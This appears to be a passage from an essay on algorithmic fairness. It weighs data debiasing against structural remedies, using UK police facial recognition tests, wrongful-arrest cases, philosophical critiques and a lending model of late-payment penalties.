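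The Home Office has since bought new software from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the software made no errors for any group on the same photos within a certain range of thresholds. Gaps between groups appeared outside that range. At a very strict setting, for example, it found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men. Even with no errors in about 3,900 searches, the actual false match rate could still be around 1 in 1,300. Lookalikes are also more likely in the national database, which has about 100 times as many photos as the one used in the test.

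Live face recognition compares the faces of people in the street with a watchlist. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports that a 2026 test of one such system, Corsight's Apollo 4, found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds examined. A small test can miss real differences, so this is weaker evidence than Idemia's error-free result.

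None of these tests isolates the effect of more varied training photos, because they compare finished products that differ in many ways. Cognitec says it has greatly reduced bias since the version the police were using, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, but an update can change the training data, the algorithm's design or both. A developer would have to train the same algorithm on two sets of photos to separate their effects. The tests do show that a large accuracy gap is not inevitable.

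### Whom police search for, stop and arrest

A false match in a retrospective search harms someone whose photo is in the database, so the risk depends partly on whom police have arrested. In the figures the laboratory used, Black people make up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales but 9.6% of arrests among the three groups it studied. Relative to population, they are arrested at about 2.4 times the rate for white people, a difference that better software cannot remove.

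The laboratory also estimated how the results would change with the mix of people police search for. This is the share of Black people among the top candidates when the right person was not in the database:

| Mix of people searched for | No threshold | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 35% | 49% |
| Same as the population | 10% | 20% |
| Same as arrests | 14% | 25% |

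The laboratory concludes that the mix can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But for Black people, switching from the population mix to the arrest mix adds only 4 or 5 percentage points, while applying the threshold, which exposes the algorithm's bias, adds 10 or 11. The table also omits part of the effect of policing, because the test database held equal numbers of photos from each group, unlike a database built from arrests.

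There is little public data on how police use face recognition. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 31,078 searches of the national database by London's Metropolitan Police in 2023–24, compared with 5,290 by Greater Manchester Police. POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, reports that 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026. These counts do not show how often police scan people of each race or in each neighbourhood, so nobody can calculate the "scans per person" in the opening formula.

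Wilding and Boffey write that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many people police had wrongly questioned. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says police held him for 30 minutes after a live camera misidentified him. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. The inspectorate also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

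CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States in recent years. A Tennessee woman sued after spending six months in jail, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio also sued after police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (*Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, ID Tech, 2026). According to Osorio's complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads.

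These cases show how a wrong match can lead to an arrest, but not how much the risk of wrongful arrest differs between groups. Measuring that difference would require the number of searches and the race of everyone wrongly arrested.

### The structural argument

The philosopher Iris Marion Young called an injustice structural when social processes put large categories of people under threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities. Later critics applied her idea to algorithms. Their argument goes roughly like this:

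1. Some injustice is structural, so it can persist without anyone being to blame.
2. Fairness methods examine one model or one decision, usually for bias against a single group.
3. A model can therefore pass a fairness test while the institutions around it keep a group at a disadvantage.
4. Treating the problem as a faulty dataset makes it a technical task, which leaves companies and their experts to define and solve it.
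5. So correcting data will not end structural injustice, and may help it to continue.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh supports the second step by arguing that fairness metrics leave out "power structures and social dynamics", as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). Anna Lauren Hoffmann similarly argues that the field repeats the weaknesses of anti-discrimination law by looking for bad actors and considering one kind of disadvantage at a time. Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who also named the portability trap, warn against drawing the boundary of a "fair" system around the algorithm and leaving out the people and institutions that use it. The fourth step comes from Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, who wrote *Beyond Debiasing* in 2021 for the campaign network European Digital Rights.

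The conclusion combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that data fixes are insufficient, and the second is that they distract from political remedies or legitimise tools that nobody should use.

### Insufficient, but sometimes a large improvement

The opening calculation shows that equal error rates can leave unequal harm, but differences in error rates can also matter a great deal. Suppose the software's error rate were ten times as high for the group that police scan more often. That group would then have 400 false matches instead of 40, and the gap between the groups would be 390 instead of 30. Correcting the software would remove more than nine tenths of the gap without any change in policing.

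A metric can also capture more of the structure than critics suggest. Counting false matches per resident instead of per scan would reveal the fourfold difference in the opening example. Hertweck and colleagues defend a limited role of this kind for fairness metrics. They argue that no real system distributes benefits and burdens perfectly, so a metric should measure whether the system's mistakes fall mainly on one group. They agree with Kasirzadeh that passing such a test does not prove a system is just. Even a count per resident would not show why police scan one group more often, or whether they have a good reason.

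### Does debiasing distract from politics?

Research on fairness tends to leave out social conditions. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that the census dataset most often used to test fairness methods contains no addresses. Software that builds newer versions of the dataset also drops addresses for all but one task. A researcher who works only with these data cannot study how neighbourhoods affect people's chances.

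The evidence from British policing is mixed. The Home Office responded to the bias by buying new software, and the police reissued their existing training and guidance, which fits the critics' account. But the Home Office also asked for the inspection that later found problems with how officers used matches. According to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, the test results came out alongside a public consultation on police use of the technology. In November 2026, the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

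The government might have done all this without the test, so the timing does not prove that measuring bias led to reform, but it does count against the claim that technical work always displaces reform. Secrecy may have delayed debate more than technical work did. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year when the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it. The ICO called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

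### Does a fairer tool legitimise its use?

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate. On this view, a more accurate tool could be worse, because it would make mass surveillance more effective and remove the objection that persuades most people, which is that the tool makes mistakes.

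There is some evidence that testing and expansion go together. The Home Office says it commissioned the laboratory's tests alongside work to significantly increase the number of face searches. If new software halves the false match rate and police then search three times as often, the number of false matches rises by half. But the published results gave critics their best evidence. Wilding and Boffey quote Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asking whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias.

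Whether police should use the tool at all is a separate moral question, as it was for the welfare recipients who opposed Amsterdam's model. The Home Office says searches help police find suspects faster and identify missing or dead people. Someone could accept a search for a missing child and still oppose scanning everyone on a shopping street. A low error rate does not settle whether either use is acceptable. Critics who want a ban cannot rely only on biased matches and need an argument that would still hold if the error rate were zero, as Guariglia's would.

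### Acting before and after the decision

Ben Green offers a way to account for social conditions without giving up on algorithms. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, he distinguishes formal fairness, which means treating similar people alike in a decision, from substantive fairness, which means helping to end social hierarchies. A college that holds all applicants to the same grade standard is formally fair even if Black applicants went to worse schools. To pursue substantive fairness, reformers would reduce the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that an unfavorable decision causes.

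For face recognition, the first strategy could mean making fewer needless arrests and promptly deleting photos that police have no right to keep, such as those the inspectors found in the database. The second could mean requiring independent evidence before any arrest, so that a false match does much less harm to an innocent person.

Green says this approach escapes the impossibility theorems that came out of the COMPAS dispute. The metrics still conflict, but the conflict matters less when a high risk score leads to something milder than jail, such as an offer of transport to court.

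In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) propose another structural remedy, which is to create more kinds of opportunity and more ways to qualify for them. They imagine a society in which everything worth having goes to warriors, whom an algorithm picks at age sixteen. Even with equal training from birth, they argue, a child with other talents would have no chance, because everyone must pass the same narrow test. In hiring, their remedy would mean preventing many employers from rejecting the same people with the same model. Correcting each employer's data separately might not reveal that problem.

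### Would it still be evidence in a just world?

*Evidence Without Injustice* distinguishes a crime camera from a crime forecast as part of a general test. The first step is to find the mechanism that connects the evidence to the outcome and determine whether it is part of an injustice. If it is, the next step is to consider whether the evidence and outcome would still be connected in a similar world without that injustice.

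A postcode may predict whether someone repays a loan because segregation kept some groups from building wealth. Without segregation, it would probably predict little, so it fails the test. Crowding at a station passes as a predictor of theft, because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too. Evidence that fails can still be used, but it calls for caution before punishing or burdening anyone. Failing can also be a further reason to offer help. For example, if a drug works badly for some patients because of poor transport, a hospital should arrange transport rather than withhold the drug. If the drug works less well because of diabetes, the evidence passes, because the biological effect would exist in a just society too, even if injustice made diabetes more common.

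One objection is that nobody knows what a just world would be like. The paper replies that certainty isn't necessary, since people can be reasonably confident that witnesses would still recognise suspects in such a world. This reply is convincing for simple cases but less so for a criminal record, which may predict later offences partly because of the person's behaviour and partly because of how police and employers treated them.

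A face match passes the test, since two photos of the same person would look alike in any society. But the opening example is unfair if police have no good reason to scan one group four times as often. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that cameras are evenly distributed, and it leaves privacy and legitimacy aside. The test can therefore identify tainted evidence, but it cannot determine where police should put cameras or whose photos they should keep.

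### Measuring conditions as well as groups

Tang and colleagues want audits to measure social determinants, meaning conditions that people share because of where they live or which institutions they depend on. School funding is a social determinant, but a postcode isn't, because it is only a label and can't be improved. They support their position with three studies.

The first is a model of college admissions with a rich and a poor region. Minority applicants live disproportionately in the poor region, and preparation depends only on region. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, and the college reserves 30 of its 100 places for them. It then admits 15% of minority applicants and 8.75% of the others, a ratio of 1.71. Tang and colleagues prove that a majority applicant from the poor region will need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich one, unless applicants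 from the rich region are at least 1.71 times as likely to reach some score. The quota is therefore more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal, which they call a paradox.

The paradox makes sense if the college admits the same share of each racial group from both regions, so that applicants compete within their own region. If it uses a single cut-off for each racial group, the majority's cut-off can never be the lower one under these assumptions, however unequal the regions are. The model still illustrates that a remedy based only on race can fail to help poor people from other groups. But it leaves out racial discrimination within a region, which a remedy based only on region would miss.

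The second study compares Black women in different parts of California. Their median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An audit that treated Black women as one group would miss these differences. The figures do not show that the areas caused the differences, because people with higher incomes can afford to live elsewhere and the deprivation index includes local incomes.

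The third study uses about 54,000 breast-screening records from an American health system. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. In a simulation, giving 10,000 women in the poor region the rich region's pattern of screening ages raised the number screened in time for early detection by about 7%, from 1,367 to 1,461. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes late screening, so a clinic would still have to find out whether transport, cost or something else delays it.

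The same approach could improve audits of face recognition. Besides error rates by race, police could publish the number of scans and false matches per resident for each neighbourhood. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) already says British forces should test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those that come from the make-up of a watchlist rather than from the software.

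### Why correct the data anyway?

One defence of debiasing is that a fairer tool may be better than the human process it replaces. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too, and stopping the model did not correct their bias. A witness or a detective can also pick the wrong face. But face recognition often adds a search instead of replacing one, because no officer could look through 19 million photos by hand. In those cases, it should be compared with the investigation that would have happened without the search. Police could make this comparison by recording how often investigations with and without face recognition lead them to question, arrest and charge the wrong person.

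Predictions can also direct help to disadvantaged people. In the Swiss simulation, giving courses first to the job-seekers at highest risk narrowed the gap between citizens and non-citizens. *Evidence Without Injustice* makes a similar case for using crime data to decide where to install street lights or pay for community mediation. These examples are a good reply to anyone who rejects all prediction in an unequal society, but they do little to justify a tool whose main purpose is to find suspects.

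Another reply is that structural reform is slow. Police chiefs changed the matching threshold and reversed the change within about a month, while inequalities in housing, schooling and arrests may last for decades. Someone at risk of a wrongful arrest next year has good reason to want better software now. A force can also pursue both remedies, replacing its software and changing its rules on arrest in the same year. They may compete for money and attention, which is a reason to set priorities but not to leave a known error in place.

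Finally, developers can say that they did not create segregation and have no authority to end it. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* takes the stricter view that data scientists and decision-makers are responsible for the social consequences of their systems. Responsibility could reasonably be divided according to what each party controls. A vendor's duties would then be limited, but would extend beyond the training data, because it can also test its software on different groups, publish the results, warn customers who use old versions and refuse to sell for some purposes. Only the police can decide whom to scan and when to arrest, and only legislators can set the limits for both.

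### Changing the threshold or changing the penalty

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi) uses mortgages to work out when changing a decision rule is enough. A borrower's chance of paying on time rises by *k* after a payment on time and falls by *ck* after a late one, so *c* measures how severe the penalty is. For someone with a chance *π* of paying on time, the expected change is

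*k*[*π* − *c*(1 − *π*)]

This is positive only if *π* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 2, as in the lending model by Liu and colleagues, borrowers need more than about a 67% chance of repaying to gain on average. If *c* is 1, they need more than 50%. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying would therefore hurt them on average if *c* is 2, but help them if *c* is 1. Changing the training data or the approval threshold cannot make the loan good for that person while *c* is 2.

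The paper also states that, when one group starts ahead at every level, no common threshold can narrow the gap between the groups' averages unless someone's chance reaches 0% or 100%. This is slightly too strong. If everyone in group A has a 50% chance and everyone in group B has a 30% chance, a threshold of 40% gives loans only to A. With *c* at 2, A loses on average and B gains nothing, so the gap narrows only by levelling down. The result holds as long as the bank approves only people who can expect to gain.

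Zhang and Hosoi then simulated 20 rounds of lending and compared three policies: changing only the thresholds, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it for the disadvantaged group alone. They assumed that the same resources would buy twice as large a reduction for one group as for everyone. The best policy depended on the starting point:

| Situation | Policy the model tends to favour |
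|---|---|
| The policymaker cares mainly about equality between groups | Change only the thresholds, often at the better-off group's expense |
| Both groups have low chances of paying on time | Reduce the penalty for the disadvantaged group, if the reduction can be large |
| Both have high chances and are close together | Reduce it for everyone, unless resources are small and the penalty is severe |
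| Both have high chances but are far apart | Reduce it for the disadvantaged group, if the reduction can be large |

A policymaker who cares most about equality should choose the purely technical policy, because thresholds can close a gap quickly by holding the better-off group back. One who cares more about raising people's chances achieves more by reducing the penalty where it does the most damage.

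In a simulation based on Massachusetts mortgage applications, the choice hardly mattered when the penalty for a late payment was smaller than the reward for paying on time, because both groups ended up paying reliably. When the penalty was larger and the policymaker could reduce it substantially, reducing it for everyone worked best. The data are rough, because Zhang and Hosoi estimated each applicant's risk from only four facts, and people too poor to apply for a mortgage are missing.

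The comparison also favours structural change because the model leaves out the cost of reducing the penalty and allows both structural policies to adjust the thresholds as well. Since it compares a technical fix alone with a technical fix plus a structural one, it is better evidence for combining the two than for choosing between them.

Lenders and governments can reduce the penalty. A credit bureau could lower scores less after one late payment, and a lender could let borrowers postpone payments in a crisis, as many did during the pandemic. In face recognition, the nearest equivalent is a rule that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. The cases in Kentucky and Britain suggest that writing such a rule is easier than getting officers to follow it, so a force would also have to check arrest files for independent evidence.
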